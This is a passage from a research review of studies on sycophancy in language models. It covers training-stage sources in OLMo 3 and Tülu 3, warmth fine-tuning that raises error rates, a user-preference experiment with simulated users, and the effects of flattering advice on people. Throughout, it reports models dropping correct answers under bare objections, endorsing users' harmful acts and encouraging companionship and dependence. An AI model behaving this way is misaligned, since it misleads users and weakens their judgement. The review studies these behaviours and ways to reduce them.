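| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
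| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In all nine, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the model's score after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that pre-training and SFT are mainly responsible and that preference training is secondary.

The 92% figure makes their case look slightly stronger than it is, because a model with no lean scores 50% on the Perez test and only the excess over 50% counts as sycophancy. By the end of SFT, Tülu 3 had 83% of its post-DPO excess, and OLMo 3 had only 68% of its final excess. Most of OLMo 3's later rise, 11.7 points, came in the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, even though that stage doesn't reward an assistant's manner.

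The ELEPHANT results are the best evidence for the role of SFT. Scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of SFT, then hardly changed. Unlike the other two tests, ELEPHANT measures how a model gives advice, which is close to what SFT examples teach.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a source in the training data. In each model, they found a direction in the activations that corresponded to agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average in SmolLM3, while SFT examples scored higher in Tülu 3 and preference examples scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were also SFT datasets, and persona-related ones tended to score high. This evidence is only suggestive,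 because a dataset can activate a direction without strengthening it.

Even if SFT makes the open models more agreeable, preference training could still contribute indirectly. Much of the SFT data came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training themselves. If raters preferred agreement, those models could have learned to agree more, and the open models could have learned this by imitating their responses.

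### A doubling at OLMo 3's DPO stage

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3 7B. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming to have checked the textbook. The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 32%, and the rate stayed about the same through the final stage.

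A search of OLMo 3's DPO data found almost no sycophancy. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 examples contained more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in 11 of these, and in none of the 11 did the model give up a right answer. Preferred responses agreed with the user's stance slightly less often (5.9%) than rejected ones (6.4%). When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred response only 10.6% of the time. If OLMo 3 had simply learned what these pairs rewarded, it should have become better at correcting people.

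Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the way the Allen Institute built the pairs. In nearly half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. The label records which model wrote the text, so no rater's taste is involved. The reward that best explains such labels is

log(P(y) under the strong model / P(y) under the weak model)

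Training on this reward moves the student towards whatever distinguishes the strong model from the weak one, including traits that don't appear directly in the pairs. On the test with objections, Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student moved in the same direction.

When Qwen3-32B's responses were labeled as preferred and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected, the trained model gave in 35% of the time. With the labels swapped, it gave in 0.6% of the time, down from 12% before training. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the preferred responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that also contrast preferred with rejected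 responses increased it at least as much as DPO.

Larger models were often more sycophantic on this test, so teachers far apart in sycophancy tended to be far apart in ability too. The data from the 15 models therefore can't fully show which gap explains the correlation. The practical lesson for developers is the same either way, because pairing a strong teacher with a weak one creates both gaps.

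### Why the 2026 studies disagree

The two studies reached different conclusions about DPO on the same model, OLMo 3 7B, so their measures must account for much of the difference. Blank and colleagues asked for short answers and objected in one sentence, without giving reasons. In SycEval, a language model wrote increasingly forceful rebuttals, up to an appeal to sources that sounded invented. OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint gave in to these rebuttals 60% of the time, and DPO added only 3 percentage points. A model can become much more sensitive to a bare "Are you sure?" while its response to a worked-out argument barely changes.

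OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used different training data. Tülu 3's developers had a language model choose the better response from a varied pool instead of pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's. Both studies found that DPO slightly lowered Tülu 3's tendency to give in. When Blank and colleagues retrained its SFT checkpoint on strong-and-weak pairs, the rate at which it gave in more than doubled. OLMo 3 was also the only family whose scores rose during preference training on all three tests Yang and colleagues used.

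Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) resolve another part of the dispute in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They separate deference, where the user states a wrong answer along with the question, from capitulation, where the model has already answered and the user objects. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, reading the probabilities each checkpoint gave to the options of a multiple-choice question.

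Those probabilities show how far ahead the correct answer was and how much of its lead the user's claim removed. The model changes its answer only if the claim removes the whole lead. If the right answer leads by 3 on the log-odds scale and the claim reduces that lead by 2, the model still gives the right answer, although the claim had a real effect. Post-training multiplied the leads by about two to twenty, so post-trained models changed fewer answers in response to a claim in the prompt, even though the claim still reduced the leads.

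Every base model already deferred to expertise, moving further in response to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong, and post-training mostly kept that order. But the base models rarely gave in to an objection that came with no argument. The three that Yao and colleagues could test gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at almost every level of certainty. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were unsure of, and 6–52% of those they were most certain of. In OLMo 2, an earlier model than OLMo 3, the rate of giving in rose at SFT, at DPO and again at the final stage. In Tülu 3, it peaked at SFT, and DPO lowered it.

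SycEval applied a different kind of pressure, which may explain why its high base-model scores seem to contradict this. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, appears in both studies. It kept most of its answers after a bare objection, but gave up about half when the user named another answer, and 59% in SycEval, where the rebuttals also supplied reasons. SycEval also differed in judging free text, which base models often garble.

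Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages on short moral stories instead of factual questions. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same position, and then had the user disagree. In most lineages, giving in was already common before post-training. The rate typically rose or fell by about 11 points between the base model and the release. These results differ from those of Yao and colleagues, perhaps because models give up a verdict written for them more easily than one they produced themselves.

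OLMo 3 7B became more likely to yield to a user's opinion before post-training, during a phase called mid-training. At the end of the main pre-training phase, a user's opposing opinion raised the chance that the model changed its verdict by 24 percentage points. Two thousand steps into mid-training, the effect was 59 points. The data in that phase include instructions, so the model was already learning something of an assistant's role. In Apertus 8B, another open model, the effect stayed low through pre-training and rose from 10 to 27 points at SFT.

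Huang and Cai also compared which stories each checkpoint gave in on. The set of stories changed a lot during pre-training and settled only in post-training, mostly by the end of DPO. For Tülu 3 70B, they used earlier checkpoints to predict where the released model would be weakest. Predictions from the checkpoint just before the released model were correct for 90% of the items picked out, compared with 50% for predictions from a different assistant built on the same base. An auditor therefore can't assume that two assistants with the same base and the same average score have the same weak spots.

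### Training a model to sound warmer

Developers often change a model's tone on purpose and expect the substance of its answers to stay the same. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this expectation on five assistants: GPT-4o, two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

The researchers took 1,617 conversations, with 3,667 model responses, from a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They had GPT-4o rewrite each response to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation, and instructed it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy. They checked this by comparing 50 rewritten messages with the originals. They then trained each assistant on the rewritten responses with SFT.

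The researchers tracked warmth by using GPT-2, a small older language model, to calculate whether a response was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Warmth scores rose quickly over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions saved after two passes. Human raters also judged the outputs warmer than the originals.

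The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, from original error rates between 4% and 35%. The abstract gives a figure of 10 to 30 points, which is much higher than any of these task averages. An Oxford Internet Institute web page (2026) gives an example of such an error. Asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, a warm model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

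Ibrahim and colleagues then added a personal remark to each question. The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, such as asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. With these, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

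Warmth training made the models less accurate in general. The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user stated no belief. Only the remaining 4 points or so of that gap can be sycophancy in the strict sense, meaning a greater tendency to go along with false beliefs.

Fine-tuning of any kind can harm a model, so the researchers ran several controls:

- They trained three of the assistants on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these models changed by between −13 and +3 points, and were lower than the warm models' in every condition.
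- They tested general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. The warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.
- They adjusted for length, because the warm models' answers were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877). The average rise in errors was still 7.0 points.
- They asked three original models for warmth through a system prompt instead of training. Errors rose here too, but by less and less consistently.

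The cold-trained models are the most persuasive control, because they rule out damage from the conversations or the training procedure alone. They can't establish that warmth is the cause, since the cold rewrites were also more concise and direct. The check on 50 messages is also too small to rule out that GPT-4o softened a few facts while warming up thousands of responses, in which case the models would have learned some inaccuracy directly from their examples. The result with system prompts makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a prompt involves no rewritten data.

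The result also appeared in all five assistants, so it is unlikely to come from one unlucky training run. However, all five date from 2024, and the researchers used a simple form of SFT. A company that rewards accuracy and warmth together might avoid the trade-off. The finding fits the steering-vector work by Kirk and colleagues, where making a model more relationship-seeking also raised its sycophancy scores.

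### Reducing sycophancy in training

Deleting sycophantic examples fails to reduce sycophancy when the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues filtered out as many as 60,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs and still couldn't reduce its sycophancy, although their method had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour in earlier work. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs of strong and weak responses were enough to produce the full effect.

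Changing which models write the responses works better. Training OLMo 3 only on the pairs that a language model had selected from a varied pool produced less than half the increase. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing preferred and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy. Pairing a strong model with a weak one lets the trained model learn from the strong model's advantage, and their approach would probably lose some of that benefit. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels would remove nearly all the sycophancy, but it would also teach the trained model to prefer the weaker model's answers.

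Developers can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues show how to subtract a penalty λ from every response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × log(mean of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses / mean of exp(r/β) over correcting responses)

If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty applies. In the café example λ is 0.5, which cancels the reward advantage and leaves agreement at 40%. Among all policies that don't increase sycophancy, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the result of ordinary training, so in theory it keeps as much as possible of what else the model learned. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model had before this training. It also requires a detector that can recognise agreement with a false belief during training, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model this way.

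In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire trained models on the strong-and-weak pairs that had made OLMo 3 sycophantic. They located the internal direction that represents sycophancy and, during DPO, penalised the model for relying on it when ranking one response above another. The model could still represent that a response agreed with the user, as long as this didn't affect its preference. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the penalty reduced sycophancy without any change to the training data, while preserving general capabilities. Such training can shift the direction, after which the original detector may miss it, but Fel and colleagues could recover it by fitting a new detector.

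Other proposals still need testing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing preference data so that it doesn't reward agreement in cases that call for correction. Yang and colleagues suggest intervening earlier, in the data for pre-training and SFT. For warm models, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. Their cold-trained models stayed accurate but lost the warmth that developers wanted.

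Developers who count only changed answers may also end up with a stubborn model. Large leads help a model keep right answers under bad objections, but they also make it keep wrong answers when the objection is good. Yao and colleagues propose that a model should keep firmly held answers under a bare objection, give credible sources more weight than discredited ones, and change its answer more readily when it was unsure. None of their 13 checkpoints did all three. Qwen2.5 Instruct did best on the third. When the user named another answer, it gave up nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

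## What do people prefer, and can simulated users predict it?

Training can make a model more agreeable or warmer, but a developer is unlikely to keep the change unless people like it. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues ran the *PRISM-X* experiment, in which 530 people from 52 countries compared four models without knowing which was which. Two of the models had received extra training on preferences the same people had given two years earlier. Participants preferred these two by a small margin. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a language model playing each participant, to test how far simulated users can replace real ones.

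### Four models side by side

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models for a dataset called PRISM. They rated up to four responses to each opening message and described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave. For the new experiment, the researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small assistant that Meta had already post-trained, and compared four models:

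- The generic model was Llama as Meta released it.
- The pooled model had further training, by DPO, on the preferences of everyone in PRISM.
- The tailored model had a variant of DPO that also learned ten "soft tokens" for each person. These are lists of numbers, not words, and they go in front of the person's message to represent that person's taste.
- The prompted model had no further training. Its system prompt described the user, either by demographic details alone or with a profile that GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier conversations and ratings.

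Each participant completed four rounds: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each round, they typed one message, saw all four responses side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and named the most they would pay for a week's subscription. The models were labelled with letters and shown in random positions.

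| Model | Share of first choices | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly payment, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The two tuned models kept their lead in every kind of conversation, including the one about emotional wellbeing. Their advantages of 4.3 and 5.8 points were modest. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so these are standardised effects of roughly 0.17 and 0.23. People ranked the tailored model above the generic one about 59% of the time.

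The payment figures come from bids. Participants were told that the software would pick one model at random and sell it to them at cost price if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the model is worth to them, because their bid can't change the price. The average bid was $2.96, and the premium for the tailored model was about 15% of that. Nobody actually paid, because the researchers had no subscriptions to sell, which they explained at the end. Participants who answered the practice questions about price correctly bid less than the others, but the premiums were the same.

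Tailoring the model to the individual added little. People rated the tailored model 1.5 points above the pooled one, but their rankings of the two after the conversation didn't differ significantly. The size of the rating gap also depends on how the analysis treats technical faults, because the pooled model more often failed to respond than the other models did. In rounds without faults, the gap was 0.7 points.

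Kirk and colleagues suggest this may be because the pooled model had learned from these same participants, among others. If they returned with the questions they had asked in 2023, the model may already have picked up what people who ask such questions like. Because the participants had supplied training data, the experiment can't show how well either model would please people it hadn't learned from. No participant used the tailored model with another person's soft tokens, a comparison that would have shown whether the small gain came from the tailoring or from some other difference between the two training runs.

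Describing the user in the system prompt made the results worse. Half the participants used a prompted model with 8 billion parameters and half used one with 70 billion, and the larger model's ratings were 6 points lower. The researchers hadn't optimised their prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading commercial models.

People were also poor at telling which model had information about them. The prompted model had a description of them, and the pooled model had nothing that identified them. Yet when they rated how likely each model was to have knowledge of their preferences, they put the pooled model 5.5 points above the generic one and the prompted model 3.9 points below it. In 79% of rounds, the opening response they liked best was also the one that felt most personalised. Participants in the steering-vector trial similarly mistook warmth for memory.

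### Why the tuned models won

Length accounts for much of what people prefer. The models that people rated in 2023 had instructions to stay under 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the ratings, but the tuned models still became wordier. Their opening responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one.

Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would choose an opening response by 1.57, so 49 extra characters, or about eight words, would multiply the odds by 1.25. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's advantage in the opening choice from a factor of 1.31 to 1.02, which is almost no advantage, and the tailored model's from 1.46 to 1.14. In the ratings after the conversation, the adjustment removed about two fifths of each model's lead, leaving 2.5 points for the pooled model and 3.3 for the tailored one.

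This doesn't prove that people reward padding, since a longer answer may contain more useful content. After the opening, preference can also affect length, because people may talk more to a model they like and so receive more text from it. The opening choice doesn't have this problem, because the models wrote their responses before anyone chose.

To see what else had changed, Kirk and colleagues compared the tuned and untuned models on traits that an automated grader, GPT-5.4, had scored out of 10. The tuned models scored higher on sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity (concrete content fitted to the user's situation instead of platitudes). They were slightly less willing to take a clear position, but this trait had no measurable relation to the ratings. A second analysis estimated how much ratings changed with each additional point on a trait, holding length and the other traits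 constant. Multiplying this estimate by the difference in trait scores gives a rough idea of how much each trait contributed to the difference in ratings.

| Trait | Rise after preference training | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Specificity makes up 55% of the 4.1 points in the last column, sycophancy 28% and relationship-seeking 17%. Length adds 1.9 points, since the tuned models wrote 297 more characters per conversation, at 0.64 rating points per 100 characters. The total is then 6.0 points, out of an actual gap of about 6.9 between the two tuned models and the two untuned ones. By this count, specificity accounts for about a third of the gap, length for just over a quarter, and sycophancy and relationship-seeking together for another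 quarter.

These shares are not causal estimates, because users help shape their own conversations and nobody randomised how specific or flattering each one was. Conversations that scored high on specificity may also have been more accurate or clearer, and the grader scored neither quality. Length and specificity are hard to separate because concrete advice takes more words. The comparison also includes the prompted model, which people liked least, so the rises would probably be smaller against the generic model alone.

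The grader is another source of uncertainty. Its scores barely changed when the researchers ran it three times on the same 50 conversations, so it is consistent, but people might not call the same responses sycophantic. If it measured specificity more accurately than sycophancy, the calculation would attribute too much to specificity. Steering one trait at a time, as the four-week trial did with relationship-seeking, would give a more reliable answer.

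The direction of the result is easier to trust than the exact shares, and we would expect that direction if optimisation amplifies whatever raters reward.

### What people said and what they did

In 72% of rounds, the model that a participant rated highest was also the one they would pay most for. The researchers also recorded which model people replied to first and how much they wrote to each one. These behavioural measures gave the same winner as the stated preferences in only about 30–39% of rounds. Two unrelated measures would agree about 25% of the time.

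For example, people rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the generic model, but they didn't write significantly more to it or turn to it first significantly more often. They did write somewhat more to the tailored model, about 13 extra characters per conversation, when they typically wrote around 200.

Part of the disagreement between ratings and message counts probably comes from the set-up. The instructions told participants to talk to every model long enough to form an opinion, which left them little freedom to write more to their favourites. People may also write more to a model because it has misunderstood them. A few minutes in a four-panel window also can't show which model people would return to, and the appeal of a warm model can fade over weeks. Still, a company that trains on ratings could end up with a different model from one that trains on message counts, even if both had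 the same users.

Participants' views about AI in general changed less. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their old description of how an AI should behave still represented their preferences. They also found it more acceptable for a model to learn about them from ratings or instructions they had deliberately provided (74 on a 100-point scale) than to infer their tastes from such things as chat history or mood (53). They liked the idea of a camera reading their facial expressions least.

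### A simulated copy of the experiment

Experiments like this are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to simulate the user. To test this practice, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, description of their values, and wishes for AI behaviour. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations from a round and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations under the same instructions before ranking them.

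Both versions got the broad order right, and their estimates of the four models' popularity correlated at 0.98 or higher with the human results. The version that read real conversations put the pooled model above the tailored one, but the human results for those two were nearly tied. With only four models, however, a high correlation mostly requires placing the two tuned models above the two untuned ones.

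Predicting individuals' favourites went much worse. GPT-4o named the participant's favourite 40% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's ratings and explicit rankings gave the same favourite in 69% of rounds, though this may overstate their consistency because they gave both answers within minutes. The 32% is barely better than always naming the tailored model, which would have been right about 31% of the time without any information about the participant.

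A model's position on the list had a large effect on how GPT-4o ranked it. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it ranked the first model listed best in 45% of rounds and the last one listed best in 7%. People ranked the model in each position best in between 23% and 29% of rounds. Shuffling the order protects the average from this bias but doesn't remove it from individual judgements.

GPT-4o's preferences about the text were closer to people's. Length and specificity affected both about equally. The paper's main text reports the same for sycophancy, but one of its appendix tables shows simulated users rewarding it slightly more than people did. The clear exception was relationship-seeking, which people valued but simulated users who held their own conversations did not.

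Real participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news, while simulated users kept to subjects such as remote work and universal basic income. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was also more sycophantic towards the model than people were, averaging 3.4 out of 10 compared with 1.2. Its messages sounded less natural, scoring 2.3 compared with 7.3 for people's. The simulated users resembled one another most when they discussed emotional wellbeing, the subject on which real people differed most.

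This matters because a model responds to what its user writes. The same four models scored 0.41 points higher on sycophancy with simulated users than with people, a difference almost as large as the 0.50-point increase from preference training. If two models react differently to an over-friendly user, a simulated test could rank them in the wrong order.

Real and simulated conversations also developed differently from turn to turn. In real conversations with the tuned models, when a user's message scored one point higher for sycophancy, the model's response scored 0.15 points higher, after adjusting for how sycophantic the model had already been. More sycophantic responses were in turn followed by slightly more sycophantic messages. With simulated users, a more sycophantic message was followed by a *less* sycophantic response, so the two sides didn't reinforce each other. These are correlations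 over a few turns, but they suggest that tests with simulated users could miss the slow mutual escalation that a developer would most want to catch.

Giving GPT-4o a written persona is a common way to simulate users, but not the most advanced one. The experiment didn't test models that other researchers have trained specifically to behave like users.

### Post-training and human-likeness

Assistants may be poor at simulating users partly because of their post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, people saw compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to show whether each was an English word.

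The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a response and measured the probability it assigned to what the person did next. A model scores well if it assigns high probability to people's real choices, including their mistakes. They compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with post-trained versions of the same models. The post-trained version predicted people less well in almost every comparison. The average standardised difference was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason and 0.07 for those trained to process images.

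Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the post-trained models' worse scores, because their top guesses also matched people's answers less often than their base models' did. A model that puts 99% on the most common human answer gets a bad score whenever someone answers differently. But if overconfidence were its only problem, its top guess would still be right as often as its base model's.

The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-following versions of Qwen, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so new assistants may predict people no worse than old ones did, even though post-training now reduces their accuracy more.

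Binz and colleagues also tried adding facts about the person, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers. This made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. It didn't help even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

The simulated participants in *PRISM-X* combined a post-trained model with a written persona, both of which did badly here. These results may therefore explain some of the simulated participants' failure, but probably not most of it, because differences of about 0.1 are small and choosing between keys in a laboratory task is very different from judging a chat about one's emotional life. Developers also can't simply switch to base models, because these don't reliably stay in the role of a user.

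A better remedy may be to train on human behaviour. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on an earlier part of the collection, predicted people's behaviour better than the original model by 0.28 on tasks it had not seen in training. The paper's title is therefore a little too broad, since training a model to give helpful and correct answers made it less human-like, but training it to imitate people made it more so.

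### Can automated graders be trusted?

An automated test also needs a way to score responses. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) built *AnthroBench* to count 14 human-like behaviours. Some are claims the model makes about itself, such as having a body, a personal history or feelings. Others build a relationship with the user, such as empathy and validation. Unusually, the developers checked the scores against the impressions of people who had talked to the model.

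Gemini 1.5 Pro plays the user in 960 conversations of five turns each. Three other models label every response for each behaviour except first-person pronouns, which the software counts. A behaviour counts as present if at least two of the three models find it. These graders agreed with human raters about as well as human raters agreed with one another. For most behaviours, people confirmed over 85% of the cases the graders flagged, although that figure doesn't measure how many cases the graders missed.

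The four assistants in the first test, all from 2024, had similar profiles. They often built relationships and used "I", especially in conversations about friendship or life coaching. Every model offered validation in more than half of its responses.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn. Ibrahim and colleagues reasonably take this as a reason to test whole conversations, because a one-turn test would have missed these cases. But it doesn't show that the behaviours become more likely as a conversation goes on, because a rare behaviour that was equally likely in all five turns would still first appear after the opening turn about four fifths of the time.

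In the check with people, 1,101 adults talked for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. A system prompt made one version show many of the behaviours and the other few. People rated the first version 4.0 and the second 3.25 on a five-point scale of human-likeness. A randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher score than one from the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. In their own words, people also described the first version in slightly more human terms.

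A large difference in the count therefore corresponds to a difference that people notice. The check doesn't cover small differences, such as those between two checkpoints. Because the prompt changed many behaviours at once, a developer also can't use the check to learn which of them mattered. Seeming human is an impression of the model, so the result doesn't show whether users trusted the model more or grew attached to it.

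The check on the simulated user was weaker. Crowdworkers read 290 of the conversations and rated Gemini, playing the user, 4.5 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.5 for the assistants. *PRISM-X* was a harder test because it compared simulated users with real ones, and the simulated users did badly.

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used single messages to test how models respond to people who treat them as companions. They read 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with ChatGPT and sorted what users did into types, such as naming the model, confiding in it or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote messages showing these behaviors, and the test used 368 of them. Another model, Qwen-3, graded the responses for traits that encourage companionship, such as flattery, human-like emotion and attempts to keep the user talking. It also graded traits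 that maintain a boundary, such as directing the user to other people or declining to be treated as a person.

All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least. When a user wrote that only the model truly understood them, Gemma-3's reply included "It really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Claude Sonnet 4 thanked the same user and encouraged them to look after their human relationships.

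A single score would have hidden how the models' behaviour varied by situation. Claude was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a person or a partner, but along with Gemma it set the fewest boundaries when users disclosed a vulnerability such as loneliness or grief. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries in those cases. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken just when users are most vulnerable, which fits Claude better than o3-mini. They also attribute the companion-like behaviour to instruction tuning, but their test can't establish this because it didn't include the base models.

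Longer responses got more labels of every kind because they had more room for each trait. Preference training tends to make responses longer, so a tuned model may get more flattery labels even if the share of flattering sentences hasn't changed. Developers can check for this by comparing responses of similar length or counting traits per sentence. The test also took only one response per message from each model, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

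### Which questions the cheap methods can answer

Automated tests work best for finding out whether a model *ever* does something. If a model tells one of a thousand simulated users that it gets lonely without them, the developer has found a fault, even if that user was unrealistic. The tests are less reliable for estimating how often real users would get that response, because that depends on what users talk about and how they write, and simulated users get both wrong.

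Graders can also detect a large change between two versions of a model, if both versions respond to the same messages and the developer accounts for response length. Before using a grader for a new trait, someone has to compare its ratings with those of human raters. High agreement between repeated runs can't replace this comparison, because a grader can make the same mistake every time.

Simulated users can predict which models most people will prefer if the differences are clear. A developer with 50 checkpoints could use them to discard the worst 40 and have people compare the rest. The developer shouldn't use them to choose between two close finalists or to predict what a particular person would like. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the models, starting some conversations from current news and adjusting the simulated users' style to match real people's.

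None of these methods can measure how a conversation affects the person having it. GPT-4o can fill in a loneliness questionnaire in the role of a participant, but it has no loneliness that the chat could change. Its answers would only predict what a real participant would say, and checking that prediction would require asking real people.

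## What does an agreeable model do to users' judgement and relationships?

Researchers need human participants to study what flattery does to people, because simulated users have no real relationships. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,405 Americans responses that either took their side in a quarrel or condemned them. People whose side the model took felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. A later three-week trial, which included a neutral model for comparison, found smaller and more mixed effects.

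### How often models take the user's side

Before testing people, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, on Reddit or in advice columns. GPT-4o sorted each answer, whether a person or a model had written it, into one of four groups: open approval of what the user had done, open disapproval, implied approval, or no clear position. The main measure uses only the open verdicts:

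action endorsement rate = open approvals / (open approvals + open disapprovals)

According to the study's abstract, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but this figure is in percentage points. The human rate was 39%, so a rate 49% higher would be only 58%. A preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists counts for each model that give rates between 77% and 94%. The mean is 87%, which is about 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high.

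The size of the gap depends on excluding every answer without an open verdict, which removes 69% of the human answers and 57–86% of each model's. Over all answers, models openly approved in about 25% and people in 12%, and two of the 11 models approved about as rarely as people did. The larger difference was in open disapproval, which people expressed in 19% of their answers and models in only 3%. Cheng and colleagues had a good reason for the exclusion, because two human annotators agreed on only 49% of cases when they used all four groups, but on 84% when they used the two open verdicts. Still, a reader of the abstract could easily think that models openly approve of most things, when most of their answers contained no open approval.

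The second set of questions came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users judge whether they were to blame. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, so the human rate of clearing the poster was 0% by design. The models cleared the poster in 51% of these posts on average, but a model that answered at random would also clear half. The result shows that models often disagree with the forum. Showing that they lean towards the user would also require posts in which the forum had cleared the poster.

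The last set had more than 6,000 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Models endorsed 47% of these on average, again counting only answers that gave an explicit verdict. Explicit endorsements made up about 10% of all their answers. This set has no human comparison.

### One response about a quarrel

In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, each of 1,605 people read one of four disputes from the forum and imagined having posted it. In one dispute, an expectant parent announces the pregnancy at a brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. In another, a wealthy person gives a cousin's teenage daughter a designer ring and handbag, and the girl's mother is furious at being outdone. Forum users had blamed the poster in all four cases, while GPT-4o's responses had supported the poster.

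Participants then read either GPT-4o's defence of the poster or a response that followed the forum's reasoning and blamed the poster. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right their behaviour had been. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologise, should do something to make things better, and should change something about themselves.
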